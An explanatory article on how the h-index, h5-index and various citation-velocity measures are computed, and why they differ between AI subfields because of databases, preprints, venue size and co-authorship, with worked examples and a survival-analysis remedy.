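# The h-index and citation velocity in AI research, and why they differ between subfields

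## How AI papers are published, cited and counted

The h-index and citation velocity measure how much other researchers cite the papers of a person, conference or journal. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. Citation velocity is the rate at which a paper or researcher gains citations, and there are several formulas for it. Universities and funders consider these figures when they hire, promote and award grants, even though the figures differ between subfields of artificial intelligence such as computer vision and learning theory. The differences come partly from how people in each subfield write and cite, and partly from how AI papers reach the public and how databases count them.

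### From reference lists to counts

A citation is an entry in one paper's reference list that points to another work. A paper's citation count is the number of works citing it that a given database has indexed by a given date, so the count can differ between databases and change over time.

Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, trace citation indexes back to 1963, when Eugene Garfield created the Science Citation Index with 613 journals and 1.4 million citations. Today software does much of the indexing. A database gets a paper's reference list from metadata that the publisher deposits with Crossref (a nonprofit that registers DOIs, the permanent identifiers of publications) or extracts the list from the PDF. It then tries to match each entry to a record of the cited work and counts the matches. An error in extraction or matching loses a citation or credits the wrong paper.

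Simple errors in extracting text from PDFs can assign a citation to the wrong paper or lose it. For *MasterSet*, Ratul, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 153,373 papers from 15 AI venues (conferences or journals) and ran them through Nougat, a program that converts PDFs into structured text. Nougat sometimes renumbered a reference list to match the order in which the body text mentioned the items, so a citation of item 13 was assigned to a different paper. It also sometimes misread a digit, which made the lookup fail and lost the citation. Ratul and colleagues had to run 9,348 papers, about 6% of the collection, through a second program.

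Publishers' metadata also has gaps. OpenAlex, a free database that relies heavily on Crossref, holds 271.3 million records, and Borrego and Urbano found no references in 64% of them. OpenAlex also discards any reference to a work for which it has no record, whereas the commercial databases Web of Science and Scopus keep it as a secondary entry. In one article that Borrego and Urbano checked by hand, OpenAlex had kept five of nine references. They also cite a comparison by Culbert and colleagues of 16.8 million recent publications that all three databases index. OpenAlex held 586 million references for these publications, about a fifth fewer than the 725 million in Web of Science and the 727 million in Scopus.

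### Preprint first, then a conference

An AI paper typically appears first as a preprint, a manuscript that its authors post on the free repository arXiv before or during peer review. Its authors then submit it to a conference, which takes full-length papers by a fixed deadline, has reviewers judge them within a few months, and publishes the accepted ones in its proceedings. Often there is no later journal version.

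In other sciences, a conference talk is a progress report and the journal article is the real publication. In computer science, a conference paper can carry more prestige than a journal article, a point that *How Productivity and Impact Differ Across Computer Science Subareas* (Wainer and colleagues, 2013) takes from earlier guidance on evaluating computer scientists. Reliance on conferences has varied by subfield. In that study's sample of 30 researchers per area, almost half of the papers from 2006 to 2010 in machine learning and in theory appeared in journals, as did about 70% of those in bioinformatics. When Ratul and colleagues chose leading AI venues more than a decade later, they included only one journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, with 3,932 papers.

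The table lists the main venues by subfield. The paper counts are sums over the venues that Ratul and colleagues collected. They give only a rough idea of scale because the data start in different years, from 2000 for NeurIPS to 2018 for ECCV.

| Subfield | Main venues | Papers in MasterSet |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems, formerly NIPS), ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning), ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations) | 59,950 |
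| Computer vision | CVPR (Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition), ICCV (International Conference on Computer Vision), ECCV (European Conference on Computer Vision) | 33,757 |
| General AI | AAAI (Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence), IJCAI (International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence) | 24,797 |
| Language processing | ACL (Association for Computational Linguistics), its North American counterpart NAACL, EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing) | 22,917 |
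| Theory and probabilistic methods | COLT (Conference on Learning Theory), UAI (Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence), AISTATS (Artificial Intelligence and Statistics) | 8,020 |
| Web and information retrieval | SIGIR (the retrieval conference of the Association for Computing Machinery), WWW (The Web Conference) | not included |
| Robotics | ICRA (International Conference on Robotics and Automation), IROS (Intelligent Robots and Systems), RSS (Robotics: Science and Systems), CoRL (Conference on Robot Learning) | not included |

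Theorists whose work lies outside machine learning publish mostly at the general theory conferences, STOC and FOCS. Many vision and language papers appear at NeurIPS or AAAI, so counting by venue puts them under machine learning or general AI rather than their own subfields.

These conferences accept far more papers than they used to. NeurIPS, for example, accepted 207 in 2005 and 5,803 in 2025, according to Ratul and colleagues. Each paper cites others, so the number of citations has also grown, most of all where the conferences are largest.

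### What each database indexes

Five databases supply nearly all the citation counts in use. In the table below, the Web of Science figures come from its owner, Clarivate, including its page on the separate conference index. The Scopus figures come from Elsevier's *Scopus Content Coverage Guide* (2023) and its newer *Overview of Scopus Custom Data*.

| Database | Operator and start | What it indexes |
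|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | Clarivate; grew out of the 1963 index | More than 22,000 selected journals; a conference index that reaches back to 1990, with over 14 million records |
| Scopus | Elsevier, 2004 | More than 100 million journal, book and conference records, among them at least 11.7 million conference papers (2023); over 2 million preprints |
| Google Scholar | Google, 2004 | Whatever scholarly text its crawler finds on the web: articles, preprints, books, reports, theses |
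| Semantic Scholar | Allen Institute for AI, 2015 | Papers from publishers, repositories such as arXiv, and the web |
| OpenAlex | The nonprofit OurResearch (now itself named OpenAlex), 2022 | 271.3 million works, drawn largely from Crossref and from Microsoft's discontinued academic database |

Web of Science and Scopus select their sources, so they miss more papers but contain less junk. Google Scholar covers the most but is the least transparent, because Google publishes no list of what it covers. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex let researchers download data in bulk, which is why so many studies of AI publishing use one or the other.

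Bulk data still needs checking. Ratul and colleagues queried Semantic Scholar for every edition of AAAI, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML in their collection and compared the results with the official proceedings. The results included 19,822 records that did not belong, such as workshop papers, duplicates and whole proceedings volumes listed as papers, and were missing 21,053 genuine papers. Some of the missing papers were too recent to appear, but AAAI 2023 was old enough and still had 1,231 wrong records and 806 missing papers. A missing paper may well be in the database as a preprint, with arXiv listed as the venue instead of the conference.

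Databases usually disagree on citation counts, even for straightforward papers. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, compared OpenAlex and Crossref counts for 120,323 papers. The OpenAlex count was higher for about 59% of them and lower for about 7%. The two counts agreed for only a quarter, even though Crossref is one of OpenAlex's main sources.

### Why journal databases undercounted computer science

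An index that covers only journals undercounts citations in a conference-based field in two ways. It has no record for a conference paper, so citations to that paper aren't counted. It also leaves out the paper's reference list, so none of the citations the paper makes are counted, including those to journal articles.

Harzing (2010), in *Citation analysis across disciplines*, looked up ten professors at the University of Melbourne in Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar. Google Scholar found 1 to 3% more citations than the journal search in Web of Science for the mathematician and the cell biologist, 25% more for the physicist, and 7.5 times as many for the computer scientist. Web of Science listed 62 of the computer scientist's articles and Scopus around 100. He is only one case, and an unusual one, because more than 40% of his Google Scholar citations went to a single book. Even without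 the book, the ratio is about four, much higher than for the other scientists.

The commercial databases have since added millions of conference papers, so the gap of 2010 may not reflect the gap today. Coverage still depends on which part of a database an evaluator searches. Clarivate recently added a wider collection called Research Commons to the Web of Science platform, but the library of Kaunas University of Technology warns researchers in a notice, *Research Commons*, that a paper in this collection does not count as "Web of Science-indexed" in research assessments. A department that judges its AI staff by a journals-only search is repeating an undercount it could now avoid.

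### One paper, several records

Preprints cause a different kind of error because some authors cite a paper's arXiv version and others cite its conference version, and a database has to recognise the two as the same work. If it keeps separate records with 30 and 40 citations, neither shows the roughly 70 that the work has received. The two records can also count as two papers in an h-index calculation.

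Matching a preprint to its published version can be difficult. The computer science bibliography DBLP lists "Image Transformer" once as an ICML 2018 paper with seven authors and once as a 2018 preprint with six, because a seventh person joined in between. Software that requires identical author lists would treat them as two works. Citation counts can also be too high. Borrego and Urbano found a *Nature* article with two records in OpenAlex, one showing 3,729 citations and the other 66,550. The journal's site gave 3,473, so the larger figure is presumably a mistake.

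*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), one of the best-known AI papers of the last decade, shows how widely citation counts for the same paper can differ. It introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. Vaswani and seven co-authors posted the preprint on 12 June 2017, presented the paper at NIPS that year, and revised the preprint until August 2023, through seven versions. The preprint has its own DOI, so software can treat it as a separate publication.

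*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAlex to compare 106,622 papers from 13 AI conferences. It gives two different OpenAlex citation counts for the transformer paper, 21,210 in its ranking of the most cited papers and 6,466 in its discussion of limitations. That discussion also gives a Google Scholar count of 206,819, which is nearly ten times the higher OpenAlex count and 32 times the lower one. The Google Scholar count will have risen since.

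Li and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenAlex keeping preprint, conference and journal versions separate, while Google Scholar tends to combine them. That is surely part of the explanation, and it might also explain why they got two different OpenAlex counts, though they do not say so. But it does not look like enough to explain the whole gap. If 21,210 and 6,466 belong to two separate records, they add up to 27,676, or 13% of the Google Scholar count. Unless OpenAlex has split the paper across many more records, most of the remainder must come from citing works that Google Scholar finds and OpenAlex lacks, or from references that OpenAlex lost during processing. How much each contributes is unclear.

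Li and colleagues argue that such undercounting does little harm to comparisons between subfields as long as all the data come from one database. That holds if the errors are spread evenly, which there is some reason to doubt. When Ratul and colleagues checked Semantic Scholar, the worst year before 2024 for missing papers was 2023 at both AAAI and NeurIPS. The database lacked 806 AAAI papers from that year but only 351 from NeurIPS, which is the bigger conference. If OpenAlex's errors are similarly uneven, a subfield could score lower merely because of where its researchers publish.

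### A few papers take most of the citations

Citations are distributed extremely unequally across papers, which would be a difficulty even with a perfect database. Li and colleagues place the middle of their citation distribution near 25 citations. The transformer paper has about 850 times as many, by their higher count.

They describe the pattern with a power law. Rank a subfield's papers from most to least cited, and the count y of the paper at rank x is roughly

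y = C · x^(−α)

where C stands for the count of the top paper and α for how steeply the counts fall. With α equal to 1, the tenth paper would have a tenth of the leader's citations and the thousandth paper a thousandth. On logarithmic axes the curve becomes a straight line, and for Li and colleagues' data the line accounts for around 80% of the variation. This is good evidence of a long tail and weaker evidence for that exact formula, since other steeply falling curves can fit such data about as well.

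When comparing groups of papers, the choice between mean and median citations matters because the two can differ greatly. Suppose ten papers have 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 24 and 940 citations. Their mean is 100, although nine of them have 24 or fewer. Their median, the midpoint of the ranked list, is 5. The mean reflects the total attention the group received, and a single highly cited paper can account for most of it. The median describes a typical paper and would still be 5 if the most cited paper had 94,000 citations.

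Wainer and colleagues drew 100 papers from 2006 for each area of computer science and looked up their citation counts in Google Scholar. In a sample of that size, a single paper with 5,000 citations adds 50 to the mean, so they based their statistical tests on medians. The mean was furthest above the median in bioinformatics, networking, programming languages and software engineering. The two most cited papers in the whole sample were both from bioinformatics.

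## The h-index and its arithmetic

Jorge Hirsch, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed the h-index in 2005 in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*. He wanted one number that would summarise a researcher's citations without letting a single famous paper dominate. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each.

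To find h, rank the papers from most to least cited and go down the list until the rank exceeds the citation count. The ten papers used earlier to compare the mean and the median rank as follows:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 940 | 24 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The fifth paper has 6 citations, which is enough for its rank, but the sixth has only 4, so an author with these ten papers has an h-index of 5. The h-index would still be 5 if the top paper had 94,000 citations, or just 6. Two more citations to the sixth paper would raise the h-index to 6.

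### What Hirsch wanted to improve on

Hirsch objected to each of the simpler measures. The number of papers measures how much someone writes but not whether anyone uses the work. One physicist in *The h-index and multi-author h_m-index for individual researchers in condensed matter physics* (2019) had 2,381 published papers and an h-index of 49.

A researcher's total citations can come mostly from a few big hits, which they may have written with many others, and review articles tend to collect more citations than original research. The average number of citations per paper penalises people for publishing more. A researcher with five papers of 100 citations each who writes a sixth that gets 40 sees the average drop from 100 to 90, even though the first five still have all their citations. Hirsch also considered counting the papers above some threshold, such as 50 citations, but any threshold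 is arbitrary and will favour some people over others by chance.

The h-index avoids these faults by requiring both papers and citations, but it discards a lot of information. In their literature review *The h-index*, Fraumann and Mutz (2021) repeat an example from Costas and Bordons. Scientist A has ten papers with 10 citations each, and scientist B has five papers with 200 each. A has an h-index of 10 and B has 5, although B has ten times as many citations. Someone with five papers of 5 citations each would also have an h-index of 5. Hirsch argued that two people with similar h-indices are comparable in overall impact even when their citation totals are very different, which is hard to accept when the totals are 1,000 and 25.

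### How h grows over a career

Hirsch used a simple model to show how h changes with time. A researcher publishes p papers every year, and each paper gains c citations in every year after it appears. The oldest papers then have the most citations, so after n years the papers that count towards h are those from the first y years, for some value of y. Two conditions determine it:

- There are h of these papers, so py = h.
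- The newest of them is n − y years old and has h citations, so c(n − y) = h.

The first condition gives y = h/p. Putting that into the second gives c(n − h/p) = h, and solving for h gives

h = cn / (1 + c/p)

The h-index therefore rises linearly over time. Total citations rise faster, roughly as pcn²/2, because the researcher has more papers each year and all of them keep gaining citations.

For a hypothetical computer vision researcher who publishes six papers a year, each gaining ten citations a year, the formula gives an h-index of about 37 after ten years: 10 × 10 / (1 + 10/6) = 37.5. For a hypothetical theorist who publishes three papers a year, each gaining three citations a year, it gives 3 × 10 / (1 + 3/3) = 15 over the same period.

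This calculation does not measure quality. If six papers a year and ten citations per paper are ordinary in one subfield, and three and three are ordinary in the other, two researchers who are equally good by the standards of their own subfields will have h-indices of 37 and 15. A committee comparing the two numbers would mostly be comparing publishing and citing habits.

Under this formula, doubling the number of papers raises h more than doubling the citations each paper gains whenever c is larger than p, which Hirsch thought was true of nearly all scientists. If the vision researcher's papers gained citations twice as fast, h after ten years would be 46. If the researcher instead wrote twice as many papers, each still gaining ten citations a year, h would be 55, although total citations would be the same in both cases. The h-index also cannot exceed the number of papers, so with 60 papers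 the vision researcher cannot have an h-index above 60, however many citations they gain.

The model is crude, since most real papers gain citations only for a limited period. It also spreads citations across papers more evenly than happens in practice. In the model, total citations are a little over 2h² for both invented researchers. Among real physicists, Hirsch found totals of 3h² to 5h², because the top papers had far more than the h citations required to count towards the index.

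### The square-root rule

The vision researcher has almost seven times as many citations as the theorist, about 3,000 against 450, but an h-index only two and a half times as high. Differences in citations generally shrink like this when they become differences in h. Yong (2014), in *Critique of Hirsch's Citation Index*, gives a formula for estimating h from total citations alone:

h ≈ 0.54 × √(total citations)

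The mathematician Yong derives this estimate by assuming that we know only a researcher's total citations and that every way of dividing them among papers is equally likely. Four citations, for example, can be split in five ways: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. Only 2+2 gives an h-index of 2, and the other four give 1, so 1 is the best guess. For large totals, the most common h-index approaches √6 · ln 2 / π (about 0.54) times the square root of the total. Canfield, Corteel and Savage had proved this in pure combinatorics in 1998, seven years before Hirsch's paper.

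Citations aren't divided among papers at random, and Yong presents the assumption as a rough simplification. It works surprisingly well for mathematicians. For someone with 1,000 citations, the estimated h-index is 17, and Yong calculates that about 98% of the possible divisions give an h-index between 13 and 20. Of the 32 associate professors he checked at three universities, 27 had an h-index within the predicted range, and the other five were outside it by one.

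Under the rule, a researcher with 4,000 citations should have an h-index of about 34, twice that of a researcher with 1,000. So if typical h-indices in one subfield are double those in another, its typical citation totals are probably about four times as high.

Data from other fields give similar results. *On the meaning of the h-index* (Redner, 2010) found that h was typically a little under half the square root of total citations among 255 physicists. *Analysis of bibliometric indicators for individual scholars in a large data set* (Radicchi and Castellano, 2013) used 35,136 Google Scholar profiles from many fields and found that h grew as total citations to the power 0.42, slightly slower than a square root. At that rate, a scholar with four times as many citations as another would have an h about 1.8 times as high. The correlation between h and total citations, on logarithmic scales,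 was 0.95, so for most people the h-index adds little information beyond total citations.

The rule greatly overestimates the h-index of authors with one enormously cited paper. The ten-paper author above has 1,000 citations, so the rule predicts an h-index of 17, but the actual figure is 5. Someone whose only publication was the transformer paper would have an h-index of 1, but the rule would predict 246, based on the 206,819 citations that Li and colleagues found for the paper on Google Scholar.

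Real cases are less extreme but follow the same pattern. The mathematician John Nash had 1,337 citations in Yong's data, which gives an estimate of about 19, but his h-index was 10. Terence Tao's Google Scholar profile had 30,053 citations, which gives an estimate of 94, but his h-index was 65. When Yong removed Tao's papers on compressed sensing, an applied topic that accounted for his five most cited papers, the estimate fell to 64 and the real h-index only to 61. Yong found that the rule almost always overestimated the h-index of people with more than 10,000 citations, in computer science as well as mathematics. AI has a disproportionate share of very highly cited papers. According to Scientific American, eight of the ten most cited papers of this century are on machine learning.

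These exceptions are a problem for the h-index because they include some of the most important researchers. Two of Redner's physicists both had an h-index of 27, but one had 1,966 citations, with no more than 197 for any single paper, while the other had 4,903, including 2,004 for one paper. Redner suggested that unusually high citations for a given h could help identify outstanding scientists, since many people with such totals had written a groundbreaking paper. Others had been the junior partner on a famous paper or had written a popular review, so total citations aren't a reliable guide either.

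### Variants in common use

Hirsch also proposed m, which is h divided by the number of years since a researcher's first paper. Dividing by years makes people at different career stages easier to compare, since h can never fall and usually keeps rising for some years after a person stops publishing. The invented vision researcher has an m of 3.75 and the theorist 1.5, so m corrects for career length but not for subfield. Hirsch pointed out that m can also be unfair to someone who published a minor paper long before starting serious research.

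Leo Egghe's g-index, from 2006, gives more credit for highly cited papers than the h-index does. It is the largest g such that the top g papers together have at least g² citations. The ten papers in the table have 1,000 citations in total, far more than the 100 needed for a g-index of 10. The author's g-index is therefore 10, twice the h-index, and would be higher if the author had more papers.

The i10-index, which appears on Google Scholar profiles, is the number of papers with at least ten citations. It is 3 for the ten-paper author. Hirsch wanted to avoid fixed thresholds like this one, and the index also depends heavily on the subfield. Under the growth model, a paper by the vision researcher passes ten citations after one year and a paper by the theorist after more than three. After ten years their i10-indices are 54 and 20.

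Researchers have proposed dozens of other variants. Fraumann and Mutz cite a 2011 meta-analysis of 37 of them, which found that 35 largely duplicated the h-index.

The usual figure for conferences and journals is the h5-index, which Google Scholar (2012) introduced as part of its venue rankings. It is the h-index of the papers a venue published in the last five complete calendar years. The 2025 edition covers papers from 2020 to 2024 and counts the citations Google had indexed by July 2025. In Google Scholar's example, a venue with five papers cited 17, 9, 6, 3 and 2 times has an h-index of 3. Google also gives an h5-median, the median citation count of the papers that make up the h5-index. In the example it would be 9, the middle value of 17, 9 and 6.

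### Why bigger venues have higher h-indices

A venue can raise its h5-index by publishing more papers of the same kind. Suppose that at each of two conferences, one paper in ten has at least 100 citations and one in twenty has at least 200. The smaller conference published 1,000 papers in five years, so 100 of them have at least 100 citations and its h5-index is 100. The larger conference published 4,000, so 200 of them have at least 200 citations and its h5-index is 200. A random paper is equally likely to have many citations at either conference.

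Hirsch noticed the same effect in groups of researchers. The condensed matter physicists in his department had a combined h-index of 118, although the highest individual h-index was 66. Pooling their papers made a longer list, which usually has more papers above any given citation threshold.

The formula that best fitted Radicchi and Castellano's profiles gives a rough estimate of this effect. It implies that, at a fixed average number of citations per paper, h grows as the number of papers to the power 0.59, so four times as many papers would mean an h-index about 2.3 times as high. They studied people, so the exponent for conferences may be different, but the direction should be the same.

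This matters when people use h5 to rank AI conferences. Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics, lists an h5-index of 337 for NeurIPS and 100 for AISTATS, which publishes far fewer papers. If the exponent of 0.59 holds for conferences, a venue eight times the size of another would have an h-index 3.4 times as high, even if their papers averaged the same number of citations. Size could therefore explain much of the gap between NeurIPS and AISTATS.

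CVPR, the main computer vision conference, also benefits from its size. CVPR (2026) advertises that its proceedings came second among all publications in Google's 2025 rankings, ahead of prestigious journals. It now accepts thousands of papers a year (4,089 in 2026, according to its announcement of that year's best papers). The ranking shows that CVPR publishes many highly cited papers, but not that a typical CVPR paper has more citations than a typical paper in a selective journal. The h5-median doesn't correct for size, because every paper it includes has at least as many citations as the venue's h5-index, and a larger size raises that minimum.

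### Hirsch's warnings and benchmarks

Hirsch wrote that a single number could give only a rough approximation of a scientist's work, and that committees should remember this when making life-changing decisions such as tenure. He also warned that typical values would differ between fields, depending on how many references papers contain and how many papers each scientist writes. A larger field produces more citations but also has more scientists to share them, so its size affects typical values less than one might expect.

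The highest h-index Hirsch found in physics was 110, for the string theorist Edward Witten, while the ten most cited life scientists of 1983 to 2002 had values from 120 to 191. The gap was smaller among new members of the US National Academy of Sciences in 2005, who averaged 57 in biology and 44 in physics and astronomy.

Co-authorship was another concern, since every author gets full credit for a paper. Suppose five researchers each write one paper a year alone, and each paper gains ten citations a year. After ten years, each researcher has an h-index of 9. If they instead put all five names on every paper, each is credited with five papers a year and has an h-index of 33 after ten years, though the work and how often others cite it are unchanged. Hirsch suggested adjusting h for the average number of co-authors when comparing people whose teams differ greatly in size.

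Hirsch also accepted that h would undervalue an author with a few seminal papers and little else, and that people working outside the mainstream would not reach the highest values. He considered a high h-index a reliable sign of accomplishment, but did not think a low one showed a lack of it. He was less worried about self-citation, though he saw that authors could inflate their h-index by citing their own papers that were just short of the threshold.

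Hirsch later became more critical of the index, writing in *Superconductivity, What the H?* (2020) that it can "fail spectacularly and have severe unintended negative consequences". His example was his own work. About half of his papers concern an unorthodox theory of superconductivity that he considers his most important contribution, yet they account for less than a tenth of his citations. He believes that high h-indices give established experts an authority that discourages students and referees from questioning them. He also concedes a simpler explanation, that his theory is wrong. The case is weak evidence that h failed, but it illustrates his earlier warning about work outside the mainstream.

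The 2005 paper's benchmarks have been more influential than its warnings. For physicists at major research universities, Hirsch suggested an h-index of about 10 to 12 for tenure and about 18 for promotion to full professor. He associated 15 to 20 with fellowship of the American Physical Society and 45 or more with membership in the National Academy of Sciences. He took an m of 1 to indicate a successful scientist, 2 an outstanding one, and 3 or more a "truly unique" individual. *Follow the Index* (2022), a critique of such measures, says that many science administrators quickly adopted his figures for tenure and promotion.

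These thresholds make little sense in AI. The invented vision researcher would reach an h-index of 12 in just over three years and 18 in under five, while the theorist would need eight and twelve years. The vision researcher's m of 3.75 would count as truly unique and rank just below Witten's 3.89, even though the researcher publishes and is cited at a rate assumed to be ordinary for the subfield.

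Co-authorship and the choice of database make the comparison worse. ICLR papers have about five authors on average, according to *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis*, a study on a personal website, and each author can count the paper in full. Hirsch took his citation counts from Web of Science, whereas AI researchers usually quote Google Scholar. For Harzing's computer scientist, Google Scholar found 7.5 times as many citations as Web of Science, which by the square-root rule would alone make an h-index 2.7 times as high.

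New thresholds for AI as a whole would have the same problem, because the vision researcher and the theorist both work in AI. Luo (2025), in *ICLR Points*, observes that publication volumes and citation practices differ enough between areas of computer science to make comparisons difficult. Any threshold reasonable for vision will probably be too high for theory.

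## Citation velocity and its competing definitions

The h-index takes years to build up and never falls, so it is a poor guide to whose work researchers are citing now. Citation velocity is meant to measure current citation, but different formulas for it can rank the same two papers in opposite orders.

### The formulas in use

Semantic Scholar introduced citation velocity and citation acceleration in April 2016. Keith Kirkpatrick, who covered the launch for Communications of the ACM, described velocity as the average rate at which an author's papers had gained citations in recent years, excluding self-citations. By July 2023 the measure applied to single papers. Semantic Scholar's *Frequently Asked Questions* defined it as a weighted average of a publication's citations over the last three years, or over fewer years for a newer paper. The page didn't give the weights or mention self-citations.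 It defined acceleration as the change in velocity over the last two years, divided by an unstated number, presumably two.

It is unclear whether Semantic Scholar still shows velocity to its visitors. An unofficial copy of the same *Frequently Asked Questions*, stored in October 2025, has both definitions, but it also describes a feature that runs on GPT-3.5, so the text may have been out of date by then. Semantic Scholar seems to have dropped the measure from the data it supplies to programmers. The documentation of pys2, a program for downloading that data, includes a field called citationVelocity, but *Paper*, the list of fields for a similar program called semanticscholar, had no such field in April 2024. Université Le Havre's *Entities and Fields Reference by Source*, from 2026, lists citation counts and influential citations but not velocity. Researchers who want a velocity today generally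 have to calculate it from citation dates.

Many studies use a fixed citation window, counting the citations a paper receives in its first one, two or five years. In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) write this count as Cₙ, where n is the number of years after publication. Dividing Cₙ by n gives a yearly rate.

Another approach is to fix the number of citations and measure the time taken to reach it. In their comparison of AI subfields, Li and colleagues define velocity as 25 divided by the number of days a paper takes to reach 25 citations, roughly the median in their data. For the most cited 20% of papers, they divide 100 by the number of days taken to reach 100 citations.

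Semantic Scholar's *Release Notes* describe another variant in its lists of trending papers, launched in August 2023, which depend partly on citations per month and partly on growth in page traffic. ACU Library's *Publication metrics* explains that the "Hot Papers" label goes to papers less than two years old with enough citations in the latest two-month period.

For researchers, *Non-cumulative measures of researcher citation impact* (2021) includes both the average number of citations per year and an "age-weighted" rate, which adds up each paper's average citations per year. Suppose a researcher has two papers, a ten-year-old one with 100 citations and a one-year-old one with 20. The plain average over the ten-year career is 12 citations a year. The age-weighted rate is 10 + 20 = 30, because it divides the new paper's citations by one year rather than ten.

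### Two papers with the same total

Suppose a slow-starting paper gains 5, 20 and 60 citations in its first three years, and a fast-starting paper gains 60, 20 and 5. The table assumes that citations arrive evenly within each year.

| Measure | Slow starter | Fast starter |
|---|---|---|
| Citations in the first year | 5 | 60 |
| Citations in the first two years | 25 | 80 |
| Citations in the first three years | 85 | 85 |
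| Plain three-year average | 28.3 a year | 28.3 a year |
| Average with the latest year counted three times and the middle year twice | 37.5 a year | 19.2 a year |
| Acceleration (third year minus first, divided by two) | +27.5 | −27.5 |
| Time to 25 citations | 730 days | 152 days |
| 25 divided by that time | 0.034 a day | 0.164 a day |
| Time to 100 citations | not reached | not reached |

The papers have the same three-year citation total and the same plain average, but the fast starter reached 25 citations almost five times as fast. An average that gives more weight to recent years puts the slow starter ahead by two to one, so it matters that Semantic Scholar didn't state its weights.

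Even two thresholds can rank the papers differently. If each paper keeps gaining citations at its third-year rate, the slow starter will reach 100 citations three months into its fourth year, while the fast starter will need three more years. The fast starter therefore ranks higher when the threshold is 25 citations but lower when it is 100.

The starting date also matters, especially in AI, where a preprint may be online for months before the conference. If the fast starter's first year begins with its preprint and the conference is five months later, the paper already has 25 citations on the day of the conference, so its time to 25 citations is 152 days counted from the preprint and zero counted from the conference. Li and colleagues decided against measuring the time to the first citation because papers on arXiv often gain citations before formal publication.

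### Why threshold measures exaggerate speed-ups

The average time to 25 citations excludes papers that never reach 25. If the threshold is near the median citation count, this excludes about half of all papers, including most of the slowest to gather citations.

In *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers*, Frachtenberg (2023) used Google Scholar to track citations to 2,088 papers from 50 computer systems conferences held in 2017. Papers with any citations took about nine months on average to receive their first. Restricting the sample to papers with at least 10 citations after five years cut that average to 6.24 months, almost a third less, because it left out the less-cited papers.

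The same problem affects comparisons with other fields. *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows* (2025) reports that economics papers take 4.08 years on average to reach their fifth citation. Frachtenberg's intervals imply between 15 and 18 months for systems papers. The difference is probably real, but the economics figure covers papers with at least five citations and the systems figure covers only those with at least ten, which makes systems papers look somewhat faster than they are.

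Comparisons over time have a worse problem, because recent papers enter the average only if they reached 25 citations quickly. A 2005 paper that took twelve years is included, but a two-year-old paper is included only if it took two years or less. The average time can therefore be shorter for recent papers even if the field has not sped up.

A hypothetical field in which nothing changes shows how large the effect can be. Six papers are published every January, and they reach 25 citations after one, two, three, four, five and six years respectively. A researcher collects the data at the end of 2024. All the papers from 2010 to 2014 have reached the threshold, in an average of 3.5 years, or 1,278 days. Only 15 of the 30 papers from 2020 to 2024 have reached it. Five of these are from 2020, four from 2021, and so on down to one from 2024. Their average is 2.33 years, or 852 days, so the researcher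 would report that the time needed to reach 25 citations had fallen by a third.

Li and colleagues report that the average time to 25 citations across their subfields fell from about 1,150 days for papers from 2000 to 2004 to about 700 days for those from 2020 to 2024. Some of this drop must come from the way the measure works, because many of the recent papers were less than 1,150 days old when the data ended.

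This is unlikely to explain the whole decline, though. Li and colleagues found the steepest decline among papers from 2010 to 2019, which had had roughly five years or more to reach the threshold. In the imaginary field, the average for 2015 to 2019 would still be 3.5 years. For highly cited papers, the time to 100 citations fell from about 1,100 days to 800 over the same decade. That figure is harder to trust, because 100 citations take longer to collect and selecting the top 20% by current citation count favours papers that gained citations quickly. AI papers probably gain citations faster than they used to, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

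### Equal windows and survival analysis

The simplest remedy is to give every paper the same amount of time. A researcher can measure the share of papers that reached 25 citations within two years, rather than how long papers took to reach 25, and leave out any paper less than two years old. In the imaginary field, that share is one third for every year of publication, so the false speed-up disappears.

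Li and Jacobson follow this rule in their data on nearly three million arXiv papers, leaving a paper out of the n-year count until it is n years old. Their data ends in April 2026, so the five-year counts include no papers after April 2021, which is a large loss in a field that moves as fast as AI. They reduce this loss by training their prediction model on windows of one to five years at once, so that a two-year-old paper can contribute its one-year and two-year counts.

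Equal citation windows also don't correct for growth in the number of papers published. A 2022 paper had many more papers that could cite it in its first two years than a 2005 paper did, so it may collect more citations without being more useful to each reader.

Survival analysis uses the recent papers too. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live after a diagnosis, when some patients are still alive at the end of the study. Those patients' cases are "right-censored", which *High-Dimensional Survival Analysis* (2022) explains as the follow-up ending before the event can be observed. For citations, the event is reaching the threshold, and a two-year-old paper with 14 citations is censored. The time it takes to reach the threshold is unknown but must be more than two years.

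In the notation of *Tutorial on survival modeling with applications to omics data* (2023), T* is the true time to the event and C is the time at which observation stops. The researcher records two things for each paper:

- the observed time T = min(T*, C)
- an indicator δ, which is 1 if the paper reached the threshold and 0 if observation stopped first.

The aim is to estimate the survival function S(t) = P(T* > t), the share of papers that still have fewer than 25 citations at age t.

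The usual estimate works one interval at a time, and at each step it uses only the papers whose progress is known. For the 30 papers from 2020 to 2024 in the imaginary field, it goes as follows:

- In their first year, 5 of the 30 papers reach 25 citations, so 25/30 remain.
- Of the papers that remain, 20 are old enough to have had a second year. Four of them reach the threshold in it, so 16/20 remain.
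- Twelve of those have had a third year, and three reach the threshold, so 9/12 remain.

Multiplying the three fractions gives S(3) = 25/30 × 16/20 × 9/12 = 0.5. Half the papers reach 25 citations within three years, the same share as in the older group, and the estimate includes papers as recent as 2024.

*The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) applies the method to Wikipedia's citations of retracted papers, measuring how long they stay up without a correction or warning. Many still had neither when data collection ended on 24 October 2024. The study kept these citations as censored cases because dropping them would have made Wikipedia's editors look quicker than they are.

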